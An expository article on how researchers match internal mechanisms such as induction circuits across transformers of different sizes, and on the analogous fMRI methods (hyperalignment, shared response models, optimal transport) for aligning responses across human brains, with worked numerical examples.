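# Matching internal mechanisms across neural networks of different architectures

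## What a circuit is, and what it means for two models to share one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Most of its findings concern one model at a time. For example, researchers know which parts of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continue a passage that has already occurred in the text. But they can't infer from this where the same mechanism is in a newer model with more layers and different internal dimensions, or whether it is there at all. Researchers match mechanisms across networks to try to find out without repeating the whole investigation. Neuroscientists have the same problem because the location of a given function varies between human brains, and some methods now used on artificial networks were first developed to align brains.

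### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, whose length is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the model predicts the next token well.

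Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. The MLP block works on each position separately, through a large row of simple units called neurons. Model sizes vary widely even within one laboratory. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) covers a series of models ranging from 4 layers, width 512 and 8 heads per layer to 40 layers, width 5,120 and 40 heads per layer.

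What ties the layers together is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In slightly simplified form, the description of GPT-2 in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) has layer $i$ turn the stream $x_i$ into

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer and $m_i$ is the output of its MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew two consequences from sums of this kind. The heads of a layer act independently, each contributing its own term, so an experimenter can delete or replace one term and leave the rest alone. And a late layer can use what an early layer wrote many steps before, because the information stays in the stream until some layer cancels it.

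Each attention head can be split into two parts. The query-key (QK) part determines where the head attends. Every position has a query vector and a key vector, and the head draws most from the positions whose keys best match the current position's query. The output-value (OV) part determines what the head copies from those positions and the form in which it adds the copy to the residual stream.

Heads and MLP blocks are easy to name and switch off, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that such large components play many unrelated roles across different texts. Single neurons often have unrelated roles too. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Many researchers therefore work with features, the properties of the input that a model represents.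 They treat each feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many units. A network can hold more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which is called superposition.

### Circuits and the evidence for them

A circuit is the subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a given task. Researchers find circuits by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that has the same form but different task-relevant information. They then replace one component's activation in one run with the same component's activation from the other. If patching an attention head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the correct answer to the clean prompt, that head carries some of the information the task needs.

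Faithfulness scores a whole candidate circuit. The experimenter leaves the circuit intact, corrupts everything outside it, and measures how well the model still does the task. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, take the formula from a benchmark named MIB:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the task score with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with everything corrupted. If the full model scores 0.90, the corrupted model 0.10 and the circuit 0.70, faithfulness is 0.75. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so a faithfulness figure means little unless the circuit's size is reported with it.

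Switching components off one at a time can be badly misleading. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to label images by copying labels from examples in its input. Switching off any one of the eight second-layer heads barely changed accuracy, and even losing the strongest lowered it by only about one percent. When they switched off all the second-layer heads except one, the strongest head still reached 98% accuracy by itself, and several others also did well alone. The heads' effects add together, and the remaining heads compensate when one is removed, so an investigator who had only switched them off one at a time could have concluded that hardly any of them mattered.

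### One circuit in two models

That experiment concerned the induction circuit, which is probably the best understood mechanism in transformers and the usual test case for comparing models. It continues repeated sequences: if the text contains A followed by B, and A turns up again, the circuit raises the probability of B. Take a text in which "Ada Lovelace" occurs early on and "Ada" has just appeared for the second time. (Suppose that each name is one token.)

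1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Lovelace" attends one step back, to "Ada", and adds to the stream at "Lovelace" a record that the token before it was "Ada".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" has a query that matches any position whose record reads "the token before was Ada". The key at "Lovelace" fits, so the head attends there.
3. The OV part of the induction head copies "Lovelace" into the stream at the second "Ada", and the model predicts it as the next token.

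The circuit needs two layers. A single head computes its attention from the contents of two positions, and the position of "Lovelace" holds no information about the preceding token until an earlier head writes it there. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. When they altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the preceding token's key, which replaces the first head, one-layer models gained the corresponding ability to learn from context.

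To find induction heads in an unfamiliar model, researchers feed it a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* used a sequence of 100 tokens. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict such a text, so a head that attends to the right earlier position and promotes the token there is very likely doing induction, wherever it is in the model.

Suppose one model has two layers, width 768 and 12 heads per layer, like the small models of Olsson and colleagues, and another has four layers, width 512 and 8 heads per layer, like the smallest in their larger series. Suppose also that the test, and a similar one for previous-token heads, picks out head 0:4 feeding head 1:8 in the first model and head 1:2 feeding head 3:5 in the second, where the first number is the layer and both counts start at zero. These head numbers are invented, except that 1:8 was an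 induction head in a two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed. Anybody who understood the first circuit would recognise the second, even though the details differ. The second model has no head 1:8, because the heads in each layer are numbered 0 to 7. The two heads are in adjacent layers in the first model and two layers apart in the second. The record "the token before was Ada" is a direction with 768 coordinates in the first model and 512 in the second.

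In Elhage and colleagues' model, a single first-layer head fed the induction heads. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads in theirs, connected many-to-many to several induction heads, so any one-to-one pairing of heads between the two models would leave some heads unmatched. They also retrained their model eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head available. Every head learned the task, some later than others. Which head ends up performing the task seems to depend largely on each head's starting weights and on which head learns it first.

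### Why a head's address means nothing elsewhere

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) presents experimental evidence that head 1 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small specialises in long repetitions. The head's direct effect on the correct next token rises sharply once the repeated stretch is long, while that of head 5 in the same layer stays about level. The label "layer 5, head 1" therefore identifies a head with a known role in GPT-2 small, but it can't be used to infer what the head in that position does in any other model, even one with the same architecture. This follows directly from the arithmetic.

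Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list the changes to a transformer's weights that leave its outputs exactly as they were. A layer adds up its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so anyone can swap head 1 and head 5 with all their weights and get the same function. The neurons of an MLP block allow the same shuffling, provided that the incoming and outgoing weights move together. Inside a head, an invertible matrix $M$ can multiply the query weights if its inverse transpose multiplies the key weights, because the two cancel:

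$$(XW_Q M)(XW_K M^{-\top})^\top = XW_Q (XW_K)^\top$$

The residual stream has a freedom of its own. Rotate it by any orthogonal matrix $G$, apply $G$ to every weight matrix that writes to the stream and $G^\top$ to every one that reads from it, and the model computes what it did before, in a different coordinate system. (This holds exactly once the normalisation step in each layer has been put into a suitable form, and some ways of encoding token positions restrict the freedom inside heads.)

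Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied the rotation to a trained model of about 200 million parameters. The change in loss, the measure of prediction error, was tiny compared with a baseline of 3.02 and smaller than the difference between training runs with different random seeds. However, they also found that some coordinates of trained models hold extreme values, up to twenty times larger than any other, which should not happen if all directions were equivalent during training. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's updates separately. Even if trained models favor certain axes, those axes have no shared numbering across models, so coordinate 300 in one model has no reason to correspond to coordinate 300 in another.

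A good part of the apparent difference between two separately trained models is labelling. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched for reorderings and rotations that align one model with another, then blended the two sets of weights. Blends of independent models usually perform far worse than either original, but after alignment the rise in loss was small or zero for pairs of vision transformers and pairs of GPT-2 models. Li and Shen, who adjust both models instead of one, got close to zero for language models of 160 million parameters, though a small rise remained at the billion-parameter scale. Because the most successful searches optimised the relabelling to make the blend work, they establish that a compatible relabelling exists but leave open whether each matched pair of heads does the same job.

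None of these freedoms moves a head from one layer to another, so they don't help match models of different depths. The three Llama-3 models that Shao and colleagues use contain 528, 700 and 1,056 components, counting attention heads and MLP blocks together. The smallest has 16 layers with 32 heads each, while the next has more layers (28) but fewer heads in each (24). Models from different families also use different tokenizers.

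### The universality claim

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, is a standard early statement of the hope that mechanisms recur despite all this. It presents three claims as speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weighted connections join features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It calls the third claim universality.

Olah and colleagues found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions, in four image classifiers with quite different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Some of these detectors also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also recognized that the older evidence, correlations between neurons in different networks, could not settle whether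 the networks had learned the same features, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would correlate strongly and still be different features. They wanted to find the same features over several successive layers of several models, connected by the same pattern of weights.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Studies of language models have since found many partial matches between circuits identified separately in different models.

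### Five ways for two circuits to correspond

The phrase "the same circuit" was still loosely defined in 2025. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposed five axes along which components of two models might correspond. Trott borrowed from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by gene expression, function, timing and wiring.

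| Axis | What would have to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components pass the same functional test, wherever they lie | Both models have heads that complete repeated random sequences |
| Position | The layer, or the relative depth | In both, those heads lie about halfway up the stack |
| Development | The point in training at which the components appear | In both, they form after about 2 billion tokens |
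| Relation | How the components interact with others | In both, they draw on a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
| Configuration | The region or shape that they occupy in weight or activation space | In both, their weights fall in the same region |

Trott regards function as the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and disagreement can be informative if it corresponds to a known difference between the models. In Trott's reading of earlier work, induction heads match well across models on function, development, relation and relative position, although they agree on relation partly by definition.

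To try the scheme out, Trott chose something simpler, the "1-back" head, which attends to the immediately preceding token. The models were Pythia models, an openly released series with checkpoints saved throughout training, in four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and nine random seeds of each size. Every model read sentences from ten English stories at 16 stages of training. The score of head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens was the average attention that it paid one step back:

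$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

where $a_t$ is the share of its attention that the head directs from token $t$ to the token before it. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it.

The timing was very regular across models. Trott took the highest-scoring head in each model at each checkpoint and fitted one smooth curve to the scores from all the models, with training step as the only predictor. The curve explained 95% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.95$). Scores rose at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, they started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The heads' positions were much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter models, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across model sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

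The result is narrower than the $R^2$ suggests. A curve fitted to each model's best head shows that every model develops some such head at a similar point in training, but it doesn't identify which one. Trott measured attention patterns, not what the heads contribute to predictions, so strictly speaking the study doesn't test the function axis. The models also come from one series with one design. Trott presents this as a minimum case, because if nothing carried over here, there would be little hope elsewhere. The axis with the strongest result often can't be used in practice, since most developers don't release checkpoints from the middle of training.

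### Three strengths of match

The strictest standard for carrying a finding from a source model to a target model is that the two share the same components in the same roles. Each head or MLP block in the source circuit must have a counterpart in the target that does the same job and connects to the other components in the same way. A researcher could then translate a list of heads to switch off in one model into a list for the other. The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found makes such matches fragile, because a job done by one head in the source may be done by three in the target.

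Two models may instead share features. Both might represent "the previous token was Ada" as a direction in the residual stream, even if different heads write it there. A map between the two activation spaces would then be enough to transfer a classifier that reads the feature, or a vector that strengthens it, without pairing up heads. But shared features do not guarantee a shared circuit, because two networks can use the same information differently.

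Two models may also share an algorithm, meaning that they carry out the same steps in the same order but divide the work differently among their components. An explanation of how one model works then also applies to the other, as do predictions based on it about what will go wrong and when, but researchers have to locate the parts again in the second model.

Sharing a behaviour is a weaker condition than any of these, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second way to do induction. An earlier head at the second "Ada" attends back to the first "Ada" and copies its position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to whatever is there. Both versions pass the repeated-token test, so a purely behavioural comparison would not distinguish them, but patching could. In the version with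 a previous-token head, corrupting what the earlier head wrote at "Lovelace" breaks the prediction. The same corruption should do little harm in the GPT-2 version, which relies on what the earlier head wrote at the second "Ada".

### What a matching method has to cope with

Any method that claims to find one model's mechanism in another faces four demands.

1. Unequal width. A rotation only makes sense between spaces with the same number of dimensions. Theus and colleagues show that a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns can place a narrow model inside a wider space without changing its function, but a wide model that was trained separately need not contain the narrow one in any such tidy form.
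2. Unequal depth. Layer 2 of 4 might correspond to layer 20 of 40, or to a run of several layers, or to nothing in particular.
3. No shared order of units. The method must either ignore the order of heads and neurons and the choice of coordinates, or solve for them. For heads, Theus and colleagues compare the products of the query and key weights and of the value and output weights, which stay the same under any change of coordinates inside the head. The method should also allow one unit to correspond to several.
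4. Proof by intervention. Similar activations can come from different features, and even identical outputs can come from different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues build, for a given prompt, a more readable substitute for a model that reproduces its outputs exactly, and they still do not take for granted that the two work in the same way. They perturb features in the original model and check whether the effects further along are the ones that the substitute predicts. A proposed match between two models needs the same treatment: change the part in the source, change its supposed counterpart in the target, and see whether the same thing happens.

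## Aligning brains by their responses to the same stimuli

Neuroscientists comparing human brains have an advantage over anyone comparing two transformers, because brains share a rough anatomical plan and location is nearly enough to match parts of one brain to parts of another. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels, often about 3 mm across. A whole-brain scan covers roughly 100,000 voxels. Before comparing people, researchers warp each person's anatomical scan onto a standard template brain and apply the same warp to the functional data. A given voxel number then refers to the same place in everyone, relative to the main folds of the brain.

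However, the same location often has different functions in different people's brains. *Bayesian Functional Registration of fMRI Activation Maps* (Wang, Datta and Lindquist, 2021) describes some of the variation between brains. Primary visual cortex can be twice as large in one person as in another. Area MT, which responds to visual motion, can differ in location by more than 2 cm (six or seven voxels) even after registration. A substantial minority of people have two cingulate sulci where others have one, and current methods can't warp one fold into two.

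The coarse layout of ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps recognise objects, is similar in most people. The patches that respond most to faces and those that respond most to places lie in roughly the same spots. But finer distinctions, such as between one animal and another, depend on finer patterns. Nobody had reported an arrangement of these patterns that held across brains when *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method called hyperalignment.

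### Matching responses with a rotation

Hyperalignment is a functional alignment method, meaning that it matches brains by how their parts respond. Everyone in the study watches the same film or looks at the same pictures, and each person's data form a matrix $X$ with one row per time point (or picture) and one column per voxel. Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022) explain in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* that the method is possible because the rows correspond across people, even though the columns need not. The rows correspond because the film fixes what everyone sees at each moment.

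Each row is a point in a space with one dimension per voxel, and over the course of the film these points trace a path. Haxby and colleagues reasoned that two people's paths have much the same shape, since both reflect the same visual information, but that the two sets of coordinate axes are badly aligned. If so, a rotation should bring the paths together. Finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

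$$\min_{R}\ \|X_A R - X_B\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

The double bars with subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, so the quantity to minimise is the total squared mismatch. The constraint limits $R$ to rotations and reflections.

The problem has an exact solution. A rotation doesn't change the size of $X_A$, so minimising the mismatch is the same as maximising the overlap $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X_A^\top X_B)$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The singular value decomposition splits $X_A^\top X_B$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries. The overlap then becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma Z)$ with $Z = V^\top R^\top U$. Since $Z$ is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and the overlap is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix. That gives

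$$R = UV^\top$$

In this example, two people, A and B, with two voxels each, look at three pictures. The numbers are invented, and each is a voxel's response relative to that voxel's average.

| Picture | A's voxels | B's voxels | A's voxels after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (5, 0) | (6, 4) | (4, 3) |
| House | (0, 5) | (−4, 2) | (−3, 4) |
| Shoe | (−5, −5) | (−2, −6) | (−1, −7) |

1. Multiply the two matrices:

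$$X_A^\top X_B = \begin{pmatrix} 40 & 50 \\ -10 & 40 \end{pmatrix}$$

2. Decompose the product. The singular values are 70 and 30, and

$$U = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^\top = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

3. Drop the singular values and multiply what is left:

$$R = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

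This is a rotation of about 37 degrees, and it cuts the total squared mismatch from 52 to 12. B's first voxel corresponds to 0.8 times A's first voxel minus 0.6 times A's second, so neither of A's voxels alone is its counterpart. An experimenter can test the map with a fourth picture. If the picture evokes (5, 5) in A, it should evoke about (1, 7) in B.

A rotation cannot remove the remaining mismatch of 12 because it preserves every distance between patterns, and the face and the house are 7.1 units apart in A but 10.2 in B. Some versions of the method add an overall scale factor, but that multiplies all distances by the same amount (here the best factor happens to be exactly 1).

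A map less rigid than a rotation would fit the training data better, but it would also have more freedom to fit noise. The main alternative is canonical correlation analysis, which rescales the data so that weak directions count as much as strong ones. *Supervised Hyperalignment for multi-subject fMRI data alignment* (Yousefnezhad, Selvitella and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing the constraint to $R^\top X^\top X R = I$ turns the problem into canonical correlation analysis. The review *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) reports that methods that mostly preserve distances tend to do better on new data, and that canonical correlation analysis did worse unless it was kept close to a rotation. Relaxing the rotation constraint slightly did help.

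### From pairs of people to a common template

Separate rotations for each of the 210 pairs among 21 people would not put everyone into one space, so Haxby and colleagues (2011) built a template in three passes.

1. They rotated the second person's data onto the first person's and averaged the two. They rotated the third person onto that average, updated it, and went on until everyone was in.
2. They rotated each person's original data onto the average from the first pass and computed a new average.
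3. They rotated everyone once more, onto this final average, and kept the resulting matrix $R_i$ for each person $i$.

In the notation of the review, the procedure looks for rotations $R_i$ that make $\sum_i \|X_iR_i - M\|_F^2$ small, where $M$ is the mean of the rotated matrices $X_iR_i$. The fitted $R_i$ can then map any other data from the same voxels in that person into the common space, and its transpose maps group data back into that person's voxel space.

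Andreella and colleagues point out that the result of the passes depends on the order in which people are aligned, so $m$ people allow $m!$ different solutions. They reshuffled the order of 31 film viewers 100 times and measured how well responses could be decoded across people each time. The accuracies had a variance of at most 0.0002, or a standard deviation of under 1.5 percentage points. The order therefore hardly matters for decoding, but it matters more to somebody who wants to interpret the aligned brain images, because a different order yields a different image.

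### Reading one brain with a classifier from others

The 21 people in the 2011 study watched the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner. Ten of them also saw still pictures in seven categories (male, female, monkey and dog faces, shoes, chairs and houses), and the other 11 saw still pictures of six animal species. The analysis used 1,000 voxels of ventral temporal cortex per person, 500 from each hemisphere.

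For the film test, Haxby and colleagues fitted the rotations on one half of the film. From the other half, they took an 18-second segment of one person's responses and searched more than 1,000 candidate segments of everyone else's average responses for the best match. For the picture test, they fitted the rotations on the whole film, trained a classifier on all but one person's responses to the pictures, and used it to predict which category the remaining person was seeing.

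| Test | Chance | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Classifier trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segment | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | impossible, as each segment occurs once |
| Seven face and object categories | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

The picture results are more impressive because the rotations came from a different experiment. The agreement between the last two columns doesn't rule out some loss of information in translating between brains, though. A classifier trained on other people has examples from nine or ten brains, compared with one brain for a classifier trained on the same person, and the extra data could compensate for the loss.

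They then asked how many dimensions the common space needs. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce the 1,000 dimensions to 35. Accuracy hardly changed, at 68.3%, 64.8% and 67.6% on the three tests. It was still rising beyond 20 dimensions. About ten dimensions were enough for either set of pictures alone, but the best ten for faces and objects worked poorly for distinguishing animals, and vice versa.

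Haxby and colleagues also used the common space to predict the outlines of a person's face-selective and house-selective areas. They projected other people's responses into that person's brain, and the resulting outlines closely matched those from the person's own data.

By the standards set for circuits, these results concern shared features. The 2020 review states that the information in a whole population of voxels is preserved across brains, and that the properties of individual voxels are secondary. Nobody switched off any part of a brain, so the results don't show whether different brains use that information in the same way.

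### The danger of a narrow stimulus set

How well a rotation works is limited by the responses used to fit it. Haxby and colleagues tested this by fitting rotations on the still pictures and applying them to the film. For the people who had seen faces and objects, accuracy on film segments fell to 17.6%, from 65.8% with rotations fitted on the film. For those who had seen animals, it fell to 28.3% from 74.9%.

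When tested within the experiment that produced them, the picture-based rotations roughly matched the film-based ones on faces and objects (62.9% against 63.9%) and beat them on animals (76.2% against 68.0%). A researcher who ran only the animal experiment would have seen an excellent alignment and no sign that it would fail elsewhere.

The film's advantage does not seem to depend on its showing the same kinds of things as the pictures. Cutting every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds after it, barely changed accuracy on the pictures (67.1% against 67.6% for the animal pictures). The amount of varied data probably explains part of the advantage. If there are fewer distinct stimuli than voxels, the matrix $X_A^\top X_B$ has a rank no higher than the number of stimuli, and the data leave the rest of the rotation undetermined. The film supplied 2,205 time points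 for 500 voxels in each hemisphere.

Wang and colleagues note that films work well for aligning responses to sights and sounds, but not for aligning the networks of prefrontal and limbic cortex, which have more to do with planning and emotion. They add that nobody had tested such alignments on pain, and they object that participants may have to watch for up to two hours. Other alignment methods don't need a common stimulus.

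### Keeping distant voxels apart

The rotation in the worked example mixed two voxels regardless of whether they were neighbours. In a region of 500 voxels, any voxel may receive a contribution from any other. Over the whole cortex, the same procedure could model one person's visual voxel as a combination of another's frontal voxels, just because their responses happened to correlate during the film. The computation also becomes very heavy, because it has to decompose a square matrix with one row per voxel.

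Guntupalli and colleagues (2016), in *A Model of Representational Spaces in Human Cortex*, restricted the mixing to voxels that share a searchlight, one of many small overlapping patches that together cover the cortex. They solved a separate Procrustes problem in each searchlight and combined the local rotations into one large matrix per person. A later study that aligns patterns of connectivity, *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties*, uses searchlights with a 10 mm radius and computes 59,412 local transformations per person.

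According to the 2020 review, the searchlight method nearly doubled the correlation between different people's responses over the course of a film. In small regions, where decoding with anatomical alignment was close to chance, accuracy at identifying film segments rose more than tenfold. Accuracy can still be low in absolute terms, as in one of the review's comparisons, where the mean rose from 1.0% to 13.7%.

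Researchers often describe a brain region by its representational geometry, the table of distances between its responses to different stimuli. Rotating the responses within a fixed region doesn't change this table, but searchlight alignment can, because it moves information across the region's borders. If some of what one person's region encodes lies just outside the corresponding region in another person, the method brings it in. In the studies that the review covers, searchlight alignment raised the average correlation between people's tables by 46% to 75%. A good part of the apparent disagreement between brains therefore came from where experimenters had drawn the boundaries.

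Andreella and colleagues object that the combined matrix is no longer orthogonal, so it doesn't strictly preserve distances over the whole brain, and that the researcher has to pick the radius in advance. Dividing the cortex into separate parcels, each with its own rotation, solves the first problem, but the researcher then has to choose the parcels, and the alignment may be poor along their edges.

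Their own method, ProMises (for Procrustes von Mises-Fisher), keeps a single rotation and builds anatomy into it as a prior, a statement made before seeing the data about which rotations are plausible. The prior is a matrix $F$ whose entry for two voxels is $\exp(-d)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. It equals 1 for a voxel and itself and falls quickly towards 0 for distant pairs. The only change to the algorithm is that the singular value decomposition acts on

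$$X_i^\top M + kF$$

instead of on $X_i^\top M$. The number $k$, chosen by cross-validation, sets how much anatomy counts. At $k = 0$ the method is ordinary Procrustes alignment. As $k$ grows, the solution approaches the identity matrix, which leaves every voxel where anatomical registration put it. In the worked example, with B's responses as the target, $k = 40$ shrinks the rotation from 37 degrees to about 21. The prior also makes the solution unique, whatever the order of the participants.

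On whole-brain data from six people who looked at eight kinds of picture, ProMises reached a decoding accuracy of 0.6 across people, against 0.4 for anatomical alignment. Because there were 39,912 voxels, this required a faster version that first compresses each person's data to as many dimensions as the data has rows. Andreella and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on their conclusion that the maps act locally. Half of the squared weight in a typical aligned voxel came from within 19 voxels and 90% from within 37. The slices were 3.5 mm thick, so 19 voxels is more than 6 cm, much further than a searchlight reaches. The prior also did not always improve decoding. In two of three visual regions, standard hyperalignment did better than ProMises when the participants happened to be in a favorable order.

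### Fewer dimensions than voxels

A rotation keeps every dimension, including those that hold only noise. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, proposed to keep only a few from the start. The shared response model (SRM) usually has its matrices on their side, so here $X_i$ has one row per voxel and one column per time point:

$$X_i \approx W_i S, \qquad W_i^\top W_i = I$$

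$S$ contains $k$ time courses that all participants share, where $k$ is much smaller than the number of voxels. Each column of $W_i$ is a map of where one of those time courses appears in person $i$'s brain. The constraint makes the columns orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.

A simple version of the fit alternates between two steps. The first holds the maps fixed and finds the best $S$, which is the average of $W_i^\top X_i$ over all participants. The second holds $S$ fixed and finds the best $W_i$ from the singular value decomposition of $X_iS^\top$, using the same formula as in the Procrustes problem. The full version adds a probability model in which each participant's data have their own noise level.

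SRM minimises $\|X_i - W_iS\|_F^2$, the error in voxel space. Minimising the error in the shared space, $\|W_i^\top X_i - S\|_F^2$, gives the same answer when $k$ equals the number of voxels. When $k$ is small, however, this second version can pick directions in which there is little activity in any subject's brain, so the subjects agree trivially. Chen and colleagues saw this happen on the *Raiders* data, where the second version's test accuracy fell as its training error fell.

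Reducing dimensions helps in two ways. Averaging over people cancels noise that is particular to one person, and limiting $S$ to a few time courses forces the model to spend them on what people have in common. Chen and colleagues measured the benefit on 16 people who had watched an episode of *Sherlock*, in a region of 813 voxels near the middle of the back of the brain. They split the participants at random into two groups and correlated the groups' average responses. With anatomical alignment, the correlation was 0.26. The usual remedy for misalignment is to blur the scans so that active spots overlap, and blurring over 6 mm raised the correlation. SRM with all 813 dimensions did about as well as the blur, and SRM with 50 dimensions did 33% better. (The two correlations run over different things, 50 features in one case and 813 voxels in the other, so the 33% is only a rough guide.)

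Chen and colleagues tested decoding more strictly by repeating the 18-second film test on three datasets, each with a different brain region, and leaving the test person out when they fitted $S$. They then used half of the film to estimate only that person's map $W$, and tested on the other half. SRM beat anatomical alignment, hyperalignment and two standard dimensionality-reduction methods on all three datasets. A new person's data can therefore be added to an existing model without changing it.

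SRM also allows unequal widths, because $W_i$ has one row for each of person $i$'s voxels, and the number of voxels can differ between people as long as each person has at least $k$. Multiplying person $j$'s data by $W_iW_j^\top$ maps it through the shared space into person $i$'s voxel space. The shared time courses are not unique, since multiplying $S$ by any $k \times k$ rotation and adjusting the maps to match gives an equally good fit. The third time course in one model therefore need not resemble the third in another.

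### What happens to real differences between people

All these methods pull people's brain responses towards an average, which can hide responses that only some people have. Chen and colleagues tested whether alignment could help to find such differences. They gave 40 people background for a 15-minute story that allowed two interpretations, with half receiving background that favoured one interpretation and half the other. Everyone then listened to the story. A classifier using raw responses from the default mode network, a set of regions spread across the brain, identified a listener's group with an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

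They then used SRM twice. First they fitted a 10-dimensional SRM to everyone and subtracted the shared response. Then they fitted a 100-dimensional SRM to each group separately and kept what its members had in common. Accuracy rose to 0.82, but neither step alone brought any improvement. They tried several values for both numbers of dimensions, so 0.82 may be slightly too high. The logic is still sound, because the first step removes responses that everyone shares and the second removes those unique to one person, neither of which can distinguish the groups.

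Hyperalignment makes people's responses more alike, but the 2020 review reports that the remaining differences between individuals are more reliable than those in anatomically aligned data. In 82% of searchlights, they recur more consistently in independent data from the same people. They also predict general intelligence better. Misalignment had apparently added enough variation to mask individual differences in content.

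If two people encode the same information in different places, alignment removes that difference from the data. Only their matrices $R_i$ or $W_i$ still record it, so a researcher who discards the matrices after aligning loses the difference.

### Matching voxels by optimal transport

Procrustes alignment and SRM allow negative weights, such as 0.8 of one voxel minus 0.6 of another. This makes them flexible but hard to picture, since brain tissue doesn't subtract one patch from another as it develops. Optimal transport doesn't use negative weights. It treats the voxels of one brain as piles of earth and the voxels of the other as holes, and looks for the way of filling the holes that takes the least work.

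The cost of moving voxel $i$ to voxel $j$ is how much their responses to the shared stimuli differ:

$$C_{ij} = \|x_i - y_j\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the list of voxel $i$'s responses in brain A and $y_j$ the list for voxel $j$ in brain B. The solution is a table $P$, the coupling, in which $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$:

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}$$

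Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of voxels in the two brains. The constraints mean that every voxel in A sends out its full share and every voxel in B receives its full share.

The three pictures from the worked example give these costs:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 26 & 6 \\ 126 & 26 \end{pmatrix}$$

A's first voxel most resembles B's second, with a squared mismatch of 6. But pairing them forces A's second voxel to pair with B's first, with a squared mismatch of 126. The average is 26 if each voxel stays in place and 66 if they swap, so optimal transport leaves them in place. The total squared mismatch stays at 52, whereas the rotation had reduced it to 12. For these data, the rotation's improvement depended entirely on its negative weight.

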